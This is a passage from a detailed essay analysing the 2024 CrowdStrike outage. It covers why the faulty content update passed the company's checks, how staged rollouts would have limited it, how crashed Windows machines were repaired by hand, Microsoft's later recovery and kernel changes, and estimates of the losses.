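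Leveson would be unlikely to excuse it, despite emphasising the role of interactions between components in accidents. The same article on spacecraft accidents criticises the programmers of the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded in 1996, for apparently omitting simple range checks, and treats this as a failure of basic safety engineering.

The answer also depends on what counts as a part. Peter Ladkin, who studies aviation accidents, argues that investigators can classify the same failure as a component failure or an interaction failure, depending on how they divide the system. If the sensor's code and the definitions file are separate parts, the connection between them failed. If both belong to a single part, the named-pipe Template Type, that part was faulty before CrowdStrike released any content for it. Ladkin adds in RVS's *Perrow's `System Accidents'* that the interface between two parts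 can itself count as a part.

### Was it a "normal accident"?

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of a normal accident after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) summarises his theory. Perrow thought that accidents were inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that people did not plan and cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects others, so there is little time to intervene. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

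Morris and Mayer, two American researchers who write on critical infrastructure, call the CrowdStrike outage a normal accident. They focus mainly on the complexity of the infrastructure that failed, such as the networks of organisations that depend on the same technology. Normal accident theory is plausible at that level, because an airline's managers could hardly have foreseen all the ways a mistake in a named-pipe detection would disrupt their flights.

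Normal accident theory is less convincing as an explanation of why the file passed CrowdStrike's checks. The coupling was tight, because sensors used new content soon after it arrived. But the sequence of events inside the sensor was short, and engineers understood it well enough to write a patch for the build tool the same day. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, a summary of Perrow's book, gives a more precise test, which is whether the system's designers had anticipated how the failures would interact. CrowdStrike's designers had anticipated that bad content might reach a sensor, so they built a validator and meant the interpreter to cope with errors. They had not foreseen this particular mismatch, but they knew about the general danger and their protection against it was inadequate.

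Perrow also believed that most serious accidents are not normal accidents. In an essay for USENIX, an association for people who build and run computer systems, the software engineer Laura Nolan emphasised that Perrow attributed most serious accidents to some combination of mismanagement, inadequate resources and pressure to produce. Nolan did not decide which kind the CrowdStrike outage was, but considered many software outages preventable with enough investment and expertise. The basic problem was well known. Some 20 years earlier, the internet company Akamai had dealt with programs that crashed on a bad configuration. Nolan was reluctant to blame individual engineers, however, because their profession has no agreed body of knowledge and they often learn about such problems on the job.

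Other writers attribute the failure to ordinary bad practice. Bernardi and colleagues list a lack of strict input validation, a missing buffer check, poor content validation and inadequate testing. Communications of the ACM's *How CrowdStrike Stopped Everything* blames programmers who did not check their inputs before sending the update. This is a little unfair, since CrowdStrike did check the content, but against the wrong number of inputs. The same article quotes John Marcato, a technology executive, who thought full internal testing followed by a gradual release could have prevented the outage.

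A tester could have written down the rule "use every field at least once" without knowing anything about the fault, and CrowdStrike adopted it for all its Template Types within weeks. Leveson rightly warns against being too quick to blame an accident on a missing test. After an accident, anyone can think of a test that would have found the fault, but it is much harder to show that engineers would have chosen that test beforehand. The warning has less force here than it would if the crash had required an unusual combination of, say, three fields and a rare version of Windows.

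Poor testing is therefore a strong explanation, at least of what went wrong in the technology. Leveson's approach is more useful for explaining why so many checks failed together and what to do about it. Someone who blames poor testing may just ask for more tests, and more tests with the same wildcard would not have helped. Dulac and colleagues similarly argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only safety measure he considered was redundancy, such as backup devices and repeated checks. Redundancy adds complexity, and extra safety devices sometimes cause accidents themselves. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Engineers can often do better by removing a hazard or simplifying the design, for example by recording the number of fields in only one place.

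### Past success as evidence

CrowdStrike said in its preliminary review that it released the new Template Instances on 19 July because of the testing on 5 March, its trust in the Content Validator and the success of earlier deployments.

All four earlier Template Instances had a wildcard in field 21, so they would have worked whether or not the sensor could handle a pattern there. Their success was therefore not evidence either way. Testing a pattern in field 21 on one machine would have been better evidence than months of running those instances on a great many machines, because the code skipped that input on every one of those machines.

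CrowdStrike also had a much longer record with other Rapid Response Content, of which it released about 4,000 updates a year. If nearly all of these worked, its staff had reason to think the process was generally reliable. But only the named-pipe form had a mismatch in its number of inputs, so the other updates had never tested what a mismatch would do.

Ladkin mentions a saying among some reliability engineers that software is either perfectly reliable or not reliable at all, since any fault is present from installation and only needs a trigger. Software specialists object to this, and it is too crude as a general rule, but it describes field 21 fairly well. The sensor worked perfectly when the field held a wildcard and crashed when it held a pattern, without the warning that a worn machine part may give before it breaks.

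Success can also affect where an organisation spends its money. According to Leveson, the Titan programme office decided that the rocket's software was mature and had caused no trouble, so it focused on the hardware. It had halved its support for monitoring software development and testing since 1994. Its risk analysis considered only problems from previous launches. Staff rated the preparation of software constants as low risk because nothing had gone wrong with it before, and a wrong constant then caused the loss.

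Nobody outside CrowdStrike knows whether something similar happened there. In *CrowdStrike: how did we get here?* (Surfing Complexity, 2024), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein complained that the root cause analysis did not explain how the company had reached this position. He asked whether a content update had ever caused a crash before, whether CrowdStrike normally chose test data the way it had for this Template Type, and, if so, why the practice had never caused trouble. The other Template Types all had the right number of inputs, so a wildcard in their tests would have had no fault of this kind to hide, which may be why the problem had not surfaced earlier.

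A few days later, in Surfing Complexity's *The “CrowdStrike” approach to reliability work* (2024), Hochstein offered a thought experiment about how sensible people might have left the gaps in place. It assumes that no content update had ever caused an incident, that CrowdStrike directed its reliability work at the causes of past incidents, and that none of those causes called for the measures it adopted after July. In that case, nobody would have had a reason to make better content checks the top priority. Hochstein did not know whether any of these assumptions were true.

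Because CrowdStrike was advertising for release engineers before the crash, The Stack thought the company had known about weaknesses in its release process. In one advertisement from June 2024, CrowdStrike asked for someone who could warn managers about release risks. But software companies hire release engineers all the time, and the advertisement is just as consistent with a growing company. Internal records of what engineers had asked for and what managers had postponed would be much better evidence.

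## Why did one update reach millions of machines in 78 minutes?

CrowdStrike released the new channel file 291 to every customer at once. Any online Windows sensor could download it immediately, until the company reversed the update 78 minutes later. About 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike already had a slower, safer way to release software, but used it only for the sensor's code.

### Code in stages, content all at once

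CrowdStrike releases new sensor code to its own staff and early adopters before other customers, who can then choose to stay one or two versions behind (settings the company calls N-1 and N-2). Mount Holyoke College, a customer, says in its help page *Understand Crowdstrike Falcon Sensor updates* that CrowdStrike updates the regular sensor about ten times a year. The college follows the recommended practice of installing the previous version each time a new one appears, so its machines run code that other customers have already used for about a month.

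Rapid Response Content went through none of these stages, and the version settings did not apply to it. Customers running N-2 received the same channel file at the same time as customers on the newest sensor. Their older code did not protect them either. Version 7.11 had been available since February, so at ten versions a year, a machine two versions behind in July would very probably have had 7.11 or later. A machine much further behind would have been safe, but CrowdStrike advises against running such old versions, and its warranty against breaches covers only the three most recent.

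CrowdStrike did not separate government machines from commercial ones when it sent the update. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the September 2024 hearing of the House Committee on Homeland Security, asked why the outage had hit federal agencies, including the Social Security Administration and CISA. Meyers replied that the update went to Windows sensors generally.

Mark Green, chairman of the full committee, asked Meyers whether updates went out worldwide all at once. Meyers said CrowdStrike had "distributed to all customers in one session" and had since changed this. Green, who called this probably his biggest question, thought a phased release would have prevented the disaster. Representative Laurel Lee asked Meyers whether he agreed that the lack of a phased approach had been catastrophic. Without saying yes or no, he replied that the company had adopted one because of the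 outage.

Meyers explained the old practice by saying that content was "strictly configuration information". He said he did not believe it was an industry standard, even now, to treat such content as code. Garbarino said competitors had complained that CrowdStrike's kernel access and frequent updates went against industry standards, and Meyers said he knew of no such standards. Representative Eric Swalwell pointed out that Symantec, another security company, had already begun releasing updates incrementally after a faulty one crashed Windows machines in 2007.

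Green also sent written questions about a report by the news site Semafor, in which almost two dozen former employees said CrowdStrike put speed ahead of quality. The company denied that a lack of quality control had caused the outage. When asked how many quality complaints its employees had made in the past year, it said it receives "a range of feedback" and gave no number.

### How much did speed matter?

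CrowdStrike says it built its business around the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a military method in which the side that completes the cycle faster has the advantage. An intruder who gets into one machine soon tries to reach others, so a detection that arrives several hours late may be useless. Meyers told the committee that CrowdStrike would keep updating as often as it needed to.

Some readers of the security specialist Bruce Schneier's blog raised the same point against staged rollouts. One wrote that attackers can have new malware in circulation within 20 minutes of a patch's release. This is a good argument for patching quickly, but it applies less to detections. A patch can show attackers the flaw it fixes, which puts unpatched machines in more danger. A new detection may show them what the vendor is looking for, but it doesn't reveal a flaw in the machines still waiting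 for it.

The urgency of the 19 July update is unclear because CrowdStrike described its purpose in two ways. In an early statement quoted by The Stack, the company said the update targeted "newly observed, malicious named pipes" that attackers were using. Some researchers connected this with a new version, released days earlier, of Cobalt Strike, a security-testing tool that criminals also use. But in its preliminary review, published five days after the outage, CrowdStrike said the purpose was to gather telemetry, or data from customers' machines, on *possible* new attack techniques.

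If the second description is right, there was little reason to hurry. Analysts might have learned most of what they wanted to know from the first one percent of machines, and the rest could have waited until the next day. If the first is right, a delay would have left some customers without a useful detection for a few hours, but they would still have had the product's many other ways of detecting an intruder.

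A rough calculation indicates how much delay would have to cost to justify releasing each update to every machine at once. Meyers said the validator had been in place for more than a decade. At about 4,000 updates a year, that suggests some 40,000 updates, one of which caused a global outage. Swalwell quoted an estimate of $5.4 billion in losses. Spread over 40,000 updates, that is about $135,000 each, or some $540 million a year. If staging would have avoided nearly all of that loss, it was worth doing unless the delay let through attacks that cost customers more than $540 million a year. One outage is very little evidence for estimating a rate, and neither Meyers nor the readers of Schneier's blog gave a figure for the attacks that speed prevents.

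The necessary delay is also shorter than some critics of CrowdStrike suggest. *The CrowdStrike Outage and Market-Driven Brittleness*, an essay by Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, argues that the update would not have been a major failure if CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. It adds that such rollouts take a lot of engineers' time and can last months for complex and critical software. A delay of months would make rapid detections pointless. But Nolan (2024), in *Consequences of Compliance*, points out that severe faults like this one usually show within minutes, while subtle ones take hours or more. A short delay therefore makes updates much more reliable, and software can do much of the monitoring.

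The case for fast updates has grown stronger since 2024. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike’s post-Mythos surge* (2026) describes how Anthropic's AI model Mythos alarmed companies that had counted on having time to fix flaws before attackers found them. The article predicts that patching will become continuous, but still recommends a pause between steps in case something goes wrong and the customer needs to roll back.

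### When does a staged rollout work?

In a staged rollout, the machines exposed to a fault are those in the groups that the update has already reached when the company stops it. Three times determine how many groups that is:

- *T*, the time to trigger, runs from the update's arrival to the first failures.
- *D*, the time to detect, runs from the first failures to the moment the company halts the release.
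- *B*, the bake time, is the wait between one group and the next.

If *T* + *D* is less than *B*, the update reaches only the first group. Otherwise it reaches one more group for each full bake time that passes, until it has reached them all.

Suppose CrowdStrike had sent the update to the 8.5 million machines in four stages, reaching 0.1% of them at first, then 1%, then 10%, then all. The table shows how many would have received a faulty file, assuming that every machine is online and downloads the file as soon as its stage begins.

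| Time from release to halt (*T* + *D*) | Bake time of 1 hour | Bake time of 4 hours | Bake time of 25 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8,500 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| 78 minutes | 85,000 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| 24 hours and 15 minutes | 8,500,000 | 8,500,000 | 8,500 |
| *Wait for the last group if all goes well* | *3 hours* | *12 hours* | *75 hours* |

The second row uses the 78 minutes CrowdStrike took to reverse the file on 19 July. With a bake time of one hour, the second group would have received the file 18 minutes before the reversal, but the damage would still have been a hundredth of what it was.

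The third row shows a delayed fault, such as one that appears only when a machine runs a daily job. Staging with short waits doesn't help, because the update reaches every machine before the first one fails. A bake time long enough to catch the fault delays the last group by more than three days, which is hard to accept when the update is meant to stop a current attack.

The 19 July file was well suited to staging. It crashed a machine the next time a program used a named pipe, so *T* was short, and a blue screen is hard to overlook. But the faulty sensor code behind the crash was an extreme case of a delayed fault. CrowdStrike released version 7.11 in stages without incident, because no content yet used field 21. The trigger came 142 days after general release, which is longer than any practical bake time. By then the code was on millions of machines, and the file went to all of them together.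 Staging the content would have kept the outage small, although staging the code could not have prevented it.

The rule also works only if somebody notices the failures in the first group. A machine that has crashed cannot report the crash, so the company has to watch for sensors that stop connecting. CrowdStrike says the number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week. If an entire 0.1% group disappeared, the total would fall by only a tenth of that variation. The company would have to monitor the group separately and compare it with similar machines that had not received the update.

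The first group also has to resemble the rest. If a fault affects one machine in 10,000, a trial on 8,500 machines has only about a 57% chance of including at least one vulnerable machine. Such a fault would crash only about 850 machines in all, but that could still be serious if they were all ambulance dispatch terminals, for example. Another of Schneier's readers noticed that a random first group might include both a critical server and the backup meant to replace it.

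Finally, rollouts overlap when a company releases 11 updates a day. If each takes 12 hours to reach everyone, five or six are in progress at any time, and with a 75-hour rollout there are more than 30. Machines then hold different combinations of new content, so it is harder to tell which update caused a crash.

### What did CrowdStrike change?

CrowdStrike added a staged rollout to the system that creates and sends Template Instances. Each new instance starts with a canary test, a trial on a small group of machines meant to catch problems before a wider release. If it passes, it goes to a series of larger groups, which the company calls rings. After each step, CrowdStrike collects data on crashes, false alarms and slow machines during a period called bake time. The instance has to pass acceptance checks before it moves on, and the company rolls it back if it finds a problem.

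Under the rings Meyers described to the committee, content goes to CrowdStrike's own machines first. Customers can then put some machines in an early adopter group, which he recommended for test systems, and leave the others to receive updates at general availability. For sensitive machines, they can delay updates further or refuse them, but those machines then lack the latest information about threats. When Representative Troy Carter asked whether CrowdStrike could override these choices if a threat was serious enough, Meyers said it could not.

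By 2026 the controls had become quite detailed. CrowdStrike's *content_update_policy*, a documentation page for administrators who manage Falcon with code, describes four categories of content that customers can set separately for different groups of machines. For each category, they can choose early access, general availability or a pause, and they can delay general availability updates by a further 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 24, 48 or 72 hours. They can also pin a category to a particular version, so that it stops updating.

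If these settings had existed on 19 July and nothing else had changed, a one-hour delay would not have been enough, because the file would still have arrived at 05:09 UTC, 18 minutes before the reversal. A two-hour delay would have avoided the file.

The exception is "system critical" content, which customers can delay or pin but not pause. The documentation does not specify which category now contains the named-pipe detections. One category is called "rapid response", but the page describes it as covering lists of things to allow or block, so it may not include everything CrowdStrike called Rapid Response Content in 2024.

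A customer's delay is useful only if other people's machines receive the update first. If every customer chose 72 hours, a fault that CrowdStrike had not caught on its own machines would reach them all three days later. Early adopters get newer protection but take a risk for everyone else. The company's own rings are more important than the customer settings because the rings work even if customers never change their settings.

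CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reports that a new Content Distribution System automatically moves content from one ring to the next, or stops it, based on key measurements. A customer dashboard shows how far each release has progressed and when a given machine last received one. But the company gives no figures for how many customers delay or pin their content, how large the first rings are, or how long the bake times last. It also leaves out the most useful figure, the number of faulty updates that the early rings have stopped.

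SiliconANGLE noticed a similar gap in August 2026. On an earnings call, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, spoke at length about containing failures in customers' AI agents, but said much less about containing a failure that starts inside Falcon. SiliconANGLE treated this as a question for further research, since an earnings call isn't suited to engineering detail.

### Why did so many organisations run the same software?

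CrowdStrike had only about 18% of the endpoint security market, yet the failure stopped services all over the world, partly because many services depend on several organisations at once. Suppose a flight depends on ten companies, including the airline, two airports and various contractors, and each has an independent 18% chance of using CrowdStrike. The chance that at least one of them does is about 86%.

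The other reason is that similar organisations often choose the same vendor. Nolan observed that many organisations in sectors such as aviation and healthcare relied on the same software. He asked whether it makes sense for all the hospitals in a region to use it, since an outage could then leave none able to take in patients from the others. Hospitals face the same rules, read the same advice and buy from the same few suppliers, so their choices are not independent. If they were, five hospitals would all pick a vendor with an 18% share only about once in 5,000 cases.

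Nolan blames compliance rules for much of this. Many organisations have to show auditors that they protect their machines, and installing a product like Falcon is the easiest way to do it. Dividing a network into separate zones or limiting what each user can do might protect it as well, but these measures take more work to carry out and much more to prove. The rules have created a captive market for CrowdStrike and a few competitors. This is a good explanation of why nearly every large organisation has such a product, but it doesn't explain why so many chose the same one.

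The essay on Schneier on Security gives a broader economic explanation. Backup systems, slow releases and limits on access to customers' machines all cost money and bring in none while everything works. When something fails, the vendor pays only a fraction of the total cost. Given these incentives, an executive will correctly decide to take the risk, and customers who save money by having no alternative system make the same decision.

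CrowdStrike's later success fits this account. According to SiliconANGLE, its annual recurring revenue had grown 25% in a year to $5.84 billion by August 2026, and none of the 217 customers the research firm Qualitate had polled since early July said they planned to leave. But customers may also have stayed because they were satisfied with the repairs or thought the product was the best available.

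Incentives cannot be the whole explanation, because CrowdStrike released its sensor code in stages under the same market pressures. One of Schneier's readers noted that plenty of companies respond to the market and still release software carefully. CrowdStrike's belief that content was only data and the value it placed on speed explain the difference between its code and content releases better than a general wish to save money does.

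The two essays also differ over what governments should do. Schneier and Raghavan want regulation to require a process of deliberately breaking systems and fixing them, as Netflix does with its Chaos Monkey tool. They doubt that a fixed list of tests would work for software. Nolan is wary of any new regulation because the existing rules helped create the problem.

### Do a few large vendors make customers safer?

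Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, concluded that government needs more diversity among its vendors. But CrowdStrike's Meyers argued in his written statement to the committee that an attack on one customer helps protect the rest, which he called "community immunity." If he is right, splitting the market among many small vendors would leave each with fewer attacks to learn from.

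The argument is plausible, but it comes from the vendor, and Meyers offered no comparison with smaller rivals. Customers in Qualitate's interviews also valued having fewer tools and less complexity, and Nolan accepts that running two sets of tools may be too expensive for some organisations. A second security product with its own kernel driver would also add another way for the machine to crash.

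Diversity helps most where one organisation or device can stand in for another. Nolan's former employer used several kinds of router, with different chips, so that one fault could not disable the whole network. Neighbouring hospitals could benefit in the same way. Diversity helps much less where every organisation or device has to work. If the ten companies behind a flight used ten different vendors, a bad update from any one vendor could delay the flight, although fewer flights would stop at the same time.

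The benefits Meyers described come from pooling information, which does not require CrowdStrike to update every machine in the same minute. A large vendor can release updates in stages and keep nearly all of these benefits, with a delay of a few hours. Customers would still depend on the vendor, and that dependence is growing. SiliconANGLE reports that 51% of CrowdStrike's subscription customers now use six or more Falcon modules, which cover areas such as identity and cloud security as well as laptops and servers. It advises customers to check that these services can fail independently and that they can recover if Falcon's own controls stop working.

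## Why did machines have to be repaired by hand?

CrowdStrike reversed the update at 05:27 UTC by releasing a good version of channel file 291. A machine that had already crashed still had the faulty version on its disk, and it could only download the new one while Windows was running. Many machines crashed again before the download finished, so somebody had to delete the faulty file from each one.

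### The race after each restart

The sensor starts early in each boot and reads its channel files from the disk. Each time an affected machine restarted, the sensor loaded the faulty rules again, and Windows crashed soon afterward, when a program used a named pipe. Windows did not skip the sensor after repeated crashes. Skipping it would have given intruders a way to disable it.

To escape this loop, a machine had to connect to the network, reach CrowdStrike's cloud and save the new file before the next crash. Some machines did this in time. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), a page of repair instructions, listed restarting as the first step, preferably with a network cable, because a cable connects much faster than Wi-Fi. The faulty file didn't have to be deleted, because the sensor would instead use any version stamped 05:27 UTC or later.

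On 23 July CrowdStrike added its own faulty file to Falcon's cloud list of known-bad files. This required no new code or channel file, and it could free a machine from the loop during the same brief connection if the network was good. Presumably the sensor could receive the listing sooner than it could download a replacement file. Customers on CrowdStrike's government clouds had to request this measure.

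A rollback therefore needs a channel that still works after the update has failed. CrowdStrike's channel ran through the sensor and Windows, and the faulty file stopped both. (An AI model on a company's own servers is easier to roll back in this respect, because the company can normally still reach the servers.)

### Deleting the file

To repair a machine by hand, someone had to start it without CrowdStrike's driver. Safe mode does this by loading only a minimal set of drivers. The Windows Recovery Environment is a small separate copy of Windows for repairs. The main commands in Microsoft's *KB5042421*, a support article, were:

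```
cd C:\Windows\System32\drivers\CrowdStrike
del C-00000291*.sys
```

The asterisk matches every version of the file, good or bad. After a normal restart, the sensor could download the current version.

The commands take seconds, but somebody had to be at the machine to enter them. Gergely's *The biggest-ever global outage*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, mentions a photograph of 120 laptops from an administrator who had 2,000 to fix, ideally in one weekend. At ten minutes each, which is a guess, 2,000 laptops take about 333 hours, and 8.5 million machines take 1.4 million hours, or roughly 700 years of full-time work. Some machines recovered without help, but the total would be very large even at two minutes each.

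Within a day or so, Microsoft and an independent developer, Adam Demasi, each released a tool that put the repair on a USB stick. CrowdStrike (2024) published instructions for its own repair disks on 22 July. These tools reduced typing and mistakes, but someone still had to insert the stick, interrupt the startup and choose the USB drive.

Microsoft (2024) added a way to start crashed machines over the local network for organisations that block USB ports for security. An administrator set up one working PC as a server to send the repair program to machines on the same part of the network. Staff might first have to visit each machine to turn on network startup in its firmware. If neither USB nor network startup worked, Microsoft suggested reinstalling the machine from a disk image.

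### Encrypted disks

Many business machines use BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. It protects the files if a thief starts a stolen laptop from a USB stick. The repair tools also started the machine from a USB stick, so BitLocker required the administrator to enter a recovery key, a 48-digit number unique to the disk.

Microsoft's tool offered two methods with different requirements:

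| Method | What happened | What the person needed |
|---|---|---|
| Windows PE, a minimal copy of Windows on the stick | The tool deleted the file itself. | The recovery key, if BitLocker protected the disk |
| Safe mode | The machine started from its own disk, and the person signed in and ran the repair. | An account with local administrator rights, and sometimes a PIN or recovery key |

Technicians could often start a machine in safe mode without the recovery key, because many machines keep the encryption key in a security chip, the TPM, which can release it when Windows starts from its own disk. If the organisation also required a PIN at startup, technicians needed either the PIN or the recovery key.

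Organisations usually store recovery keys centrally, and CrowdStrike linked to instructions for retrieving them from several management systems. If such a system ran on a Windows server with Falcon, staff might have had to repair that server first. The tools in CrowdStrike's *Building Falcon Windows Host Recovery ISOs* (2024) could read the keys from a prepared list, which was much faster than typing 48 digits at each machine. But losing a USB stick with all of an organisation's recovery keys on it would be a serious security problem.

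### Remote laptops and cloud servers

CrowdStrike made a video showing remote workers how to repair their crashed laptops if their IT department told them to. Many employers deliberately withhold administrator rights and recovery keys from staff, so their IT departments had to either give employees what they needed for the repair or get the laptops back.

Administrators can't plug a USB stick into a cloud server, but they can open its disk from another server. CrowdStrike told them to detach the disk from the crashed server, back it up, attach it to a working server, delete the faulty file and move the disk back. They could also restore a copy saved before 04:09 UTC, but they would lose any data written after that copy was made. On Hyper-V, Microsoft's software for running virtual machines, administrators could attach the repair program as a virtual DVD.

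Repairing thousands of virtual servers was slow, but administrators could do it remotely and script much of the work, because a virtual machine's controls are outside the copy of Windows that crashed. An ordinary office PC had no such controls unless its owner had bought and set up separate hardware for remote control.

### How quickly did machines come back?

CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of Windows sensors were online at 5 p.m. Pacific time on 24 July, almost six days after the update, and about 99% at the same time on 29 July.

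Both percentages compare the number of connected sensors with the number before the update. They include machines that never crashed, so they don't show what share of the crashed machines had recovered. CrowdStrike didn't say how many Windows sensors it had in total, but if there were 20 million, a shortfall of 3% would be 600,000 machines, or 7% of the 8.5 million that crashed.

The number of connected sensors normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the 99% figure could mean a complete recovery or that many machines were still out of service. In the example above, the missing 1% would be 200,000 machines. CrowdStrike called this its final measurement, and the method could not have shown much more about the recovery.

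An online sensor is also not the same as a working service. Delta Air Lines, for one, took days to restore its normal schedule.

### Repairing a machine that cannot start

In November 2024 Microsoft introduced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a set of changes to Windows and to its rules for security companies. Quick Machine Recovery is the part that most directly addresses the repair problem. Microsoft released it in August 2025, according to the company's *Preparing for what's next* (2025).

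Microsoft's *Quick Machine Recovery in Windows* describes how a machine that has failed to start several times switches to the recovery environment, connects to the internet and checks Microsoft's servers for a fix to a known, widespread problem. The machine applies any fix it finds and restarts. If Windows still fails to start, the machine repeats the process. On 19 July 2024, such a system could have deleted channel file 291 from many machines at once, after Microsoft had prepared the repair.

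However, most of the machines that crashed that day belonged to organisations. According to Microsoft's *Quick machine recovery* documentation, the cloud repair is off by default on machines that organisations manage, though it is on by default for home users and unmanaged PCs with Windows Pro. The feature also requires a recent version of Windows 11. In November 2025 the recovery environment could connect by network cable, but Microsoft was still working on support for the Wi-Fi systems that large organisations use.

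One reason to leave the decision to customers is that Quick Machine Recovery lets another company change a huge number of machines at once, and a bad repair could damage data. A notice reproduced in *More control for Windows Autopatch updates* announced that administrators would be able to approve, delay or pause these repairs, and that the controls would reach all customers by 15 October 2026. Waiting for approval does more harm here than with an ordinary update, because the machines are already down. An organisation that wants to benefit needs to turn the feature on and test it before an outage.

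Microsoft has also added a tool for smaller failures, Point-in-time restore, which returns a PC to an earlier state using a copy saved on its own disk. According to van der Woude's *Configuring Point-in-time restore in Windows* (2026), the tool was generally available by August 2026, and administrators could manage it through Intune, Microsoft's device management service. It would suit a fault that Microsoft has not diagnosed or that affects only one organisation.

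Recovery tools for servers are further behind. Microsoft's *Configure quick machine recovery by using Group Policy* (2026), updated in October, covers Windows Server 2025. On 17 November, Microsoft's *Get your Arc-enabled Windows servers back online faster with Windows Recovery Environment* (2026) announced a preview of recovery tools for servers outside the company's own cloud, including those in remote data centres and branch offices.

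### New release rules for security companies

Microsoft also changed the terms on which security companies can supply drivers for Windows. Since 1 April 2025, antivirus companies have had to meet version 3.0 of the Microsoft Virus Initiative's requirements to keep the right to have their antivirus drivers signed. Windows normally refuses to load an unsigned kernel driver, so Microsoft has considerable power to enforce these requirements.

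Microsoft says the rules require rigorous testing, a process for responding to incidents, and gradual releases through deployment rings. CrowdStrike had adopted rings before the rules took effect, but the rules also bind its competitors. Microsoft's overview gives no minimum size for the first ring and no minimum wait before the next. If the rule itself is equally loose, a company could comply with rings only minutes apart.

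### Should security products leave the kernel?

On 17 November 2026 Microsoft made the Windows endpoint security platform generally available on Windows 11. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains that the platform notifies a security product running in user mode about activity involving files, programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which keeps track of system resources. The product can then block the activity. Microsoft's code does the work in the kernel, so a crash in the security product should leave Windows running.

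A product in user mode can still cause trouble, for example with a rule that blocks a program Windows needs to start. Microsoft says the platform includes ways to recover from this.

Security vendors have only begun to move their products out of the Windows kernel. Bitdefender and Sophos planned their first such products for the last quarter of 2026, with Bitdefender starting with its free antivirus. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview of Microsoft's Defender are due in the first quarter of 2027. ESET plans to follow in February, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI in the first half of the year. These products will move only partly out of the kernel (Cimpanu, 2026, *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*).

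CrowdStrike defends its kernel access partly by arguing that security companies would see less if they moved out of the kernel completely. The notifications from Microsoft's new platform cover much of what a kernel driver can see, but Microsoft decides what they include. If attackers find a technique that those notifications miss, a company with its own driver can start watching for it without waiting for Microsoft. Microsoft's announcement does not list named pipes separately, so it is unclear whether the detection that failed in July 2024 could run on the platform.

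Another objection to running a security product in user mode is that an attacker could disable it more easily. Symantec argued this in 2006, when Microsoft planned to use PatchGuard in Windows Vista to stop other software from modifying the kernel. Symantec said PatchGuard would block the feature that kept malicious programs from tampering with its product. Microsoft replied that it was closing the kernel to attackers and had never meant anyone to use that access. Windows can now stop an ordinary administrator from tampering with a security program in user mode. This doesn't help against an attacker who is already in the kernel, but such an attacker can disable a kernel driver as well.

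The third concern is competition, because Microsoft controls Windows and also sells Defender. After the outage, a Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company could not legally close the kernel as Apple had. In 2009, Microsoft had agreed with the European Commission to give security companies the same access to Windows that it has itself. Gergely noted that Microsoft could meet this condition by moving its own security product out of the kernel too, although that would require a lot of redesign and rivals would probably complain. The agreement prevented Microsoft from excluding only its competitors, but it did not require anyone to run detection rules in the kernel.

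Apple's experience suggests that moving security software out of the kernel is technically possible. Apple spent years encouraging outside developers to leave the macOS kernel and provided replacements for what they had used there. But it had fewer business customers with old drivers to support, and its experience does not show whether Windows security products would lose useful detections if they left the kernel.

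Microsoft has dealt with the competition problem partly by involving the security companies in the platform's design, which Cimpanu interprets as a way to avoid accusations of favouring Defender. It has also promised to keep supporting other companies' kernel drivers. This protects rivals if the platform proves inadequate, but it also means their drivers can still crash Windows. If many products come to depend on the platform, a fault in Microsoft's code could affect all of them at once.

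CrowdStrike intends to use the platform to "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has, according to Alex Ionescu, its chief technology innovation officer. He did not mention moving the Content Interpreter out of the kernel, so a faulty channel file may still be able to crash Windows after Falcon adopts the platform.

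## What did the outage cost, and who paid?

CrowdStrike's customers and their insurers paid for most of the damage. The best-known estimate of the direct loss to the largest American companies is $5.4 billion, but there is no reliable worldwide total. CrowdStrike's own expenses from the outage, after insurance, came to about $181 million by the end of July 2026.

### What the $5.4 billion covers

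Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure, estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion. Its report, *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), appeared five days after the outage, before most companies had counted their losses. The estimate leaves out Microsoft and all companies outside the Fortune 500. It puts the average loss at $44 million for each of the roughly 125 companies affected.

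Healthcare companies lost the most, at $1.938 billion, followed by banks at $1.149 billion. The six airlines together lost about $860 million, less than two days of their normal revenue. The 130 manufacturers together lost only $36 million, less than six minutes of revenue.

Parametrix says its full report, *CrowdStrike’s Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), draws on 54 billion data points about the past performance of cloud services and on live monitoring of 6,000 technology businesses. The report does not give the formula for converting an interruption into a dollar figure. Data on online services may also be a weak guide to losses at airports and hospitals, where many of the crashed machines were ordinary PCs that somebody had to repair by hand.

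The airline figure is plausible given what two airlines later reported. Delta put its net loss at $500 million and United put its at about $114 million, which would leave about $246 million for the other four. Delta lost about three and a half times the airline average.

The $5.4 billion leaves out smaller companies, governments and every organisation outside the United States. Parametrix also did not count ripple effects, such as the losses of a business whose software supplier went down, or the time that stranded passengers lost. Including all of this would make the total higher. But adding up company losses overstates the cost to the economy when another company gains the lost business, for example when a Delta passenger gave up and bought a ticket from a different airline.

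### How much did insurance cover?

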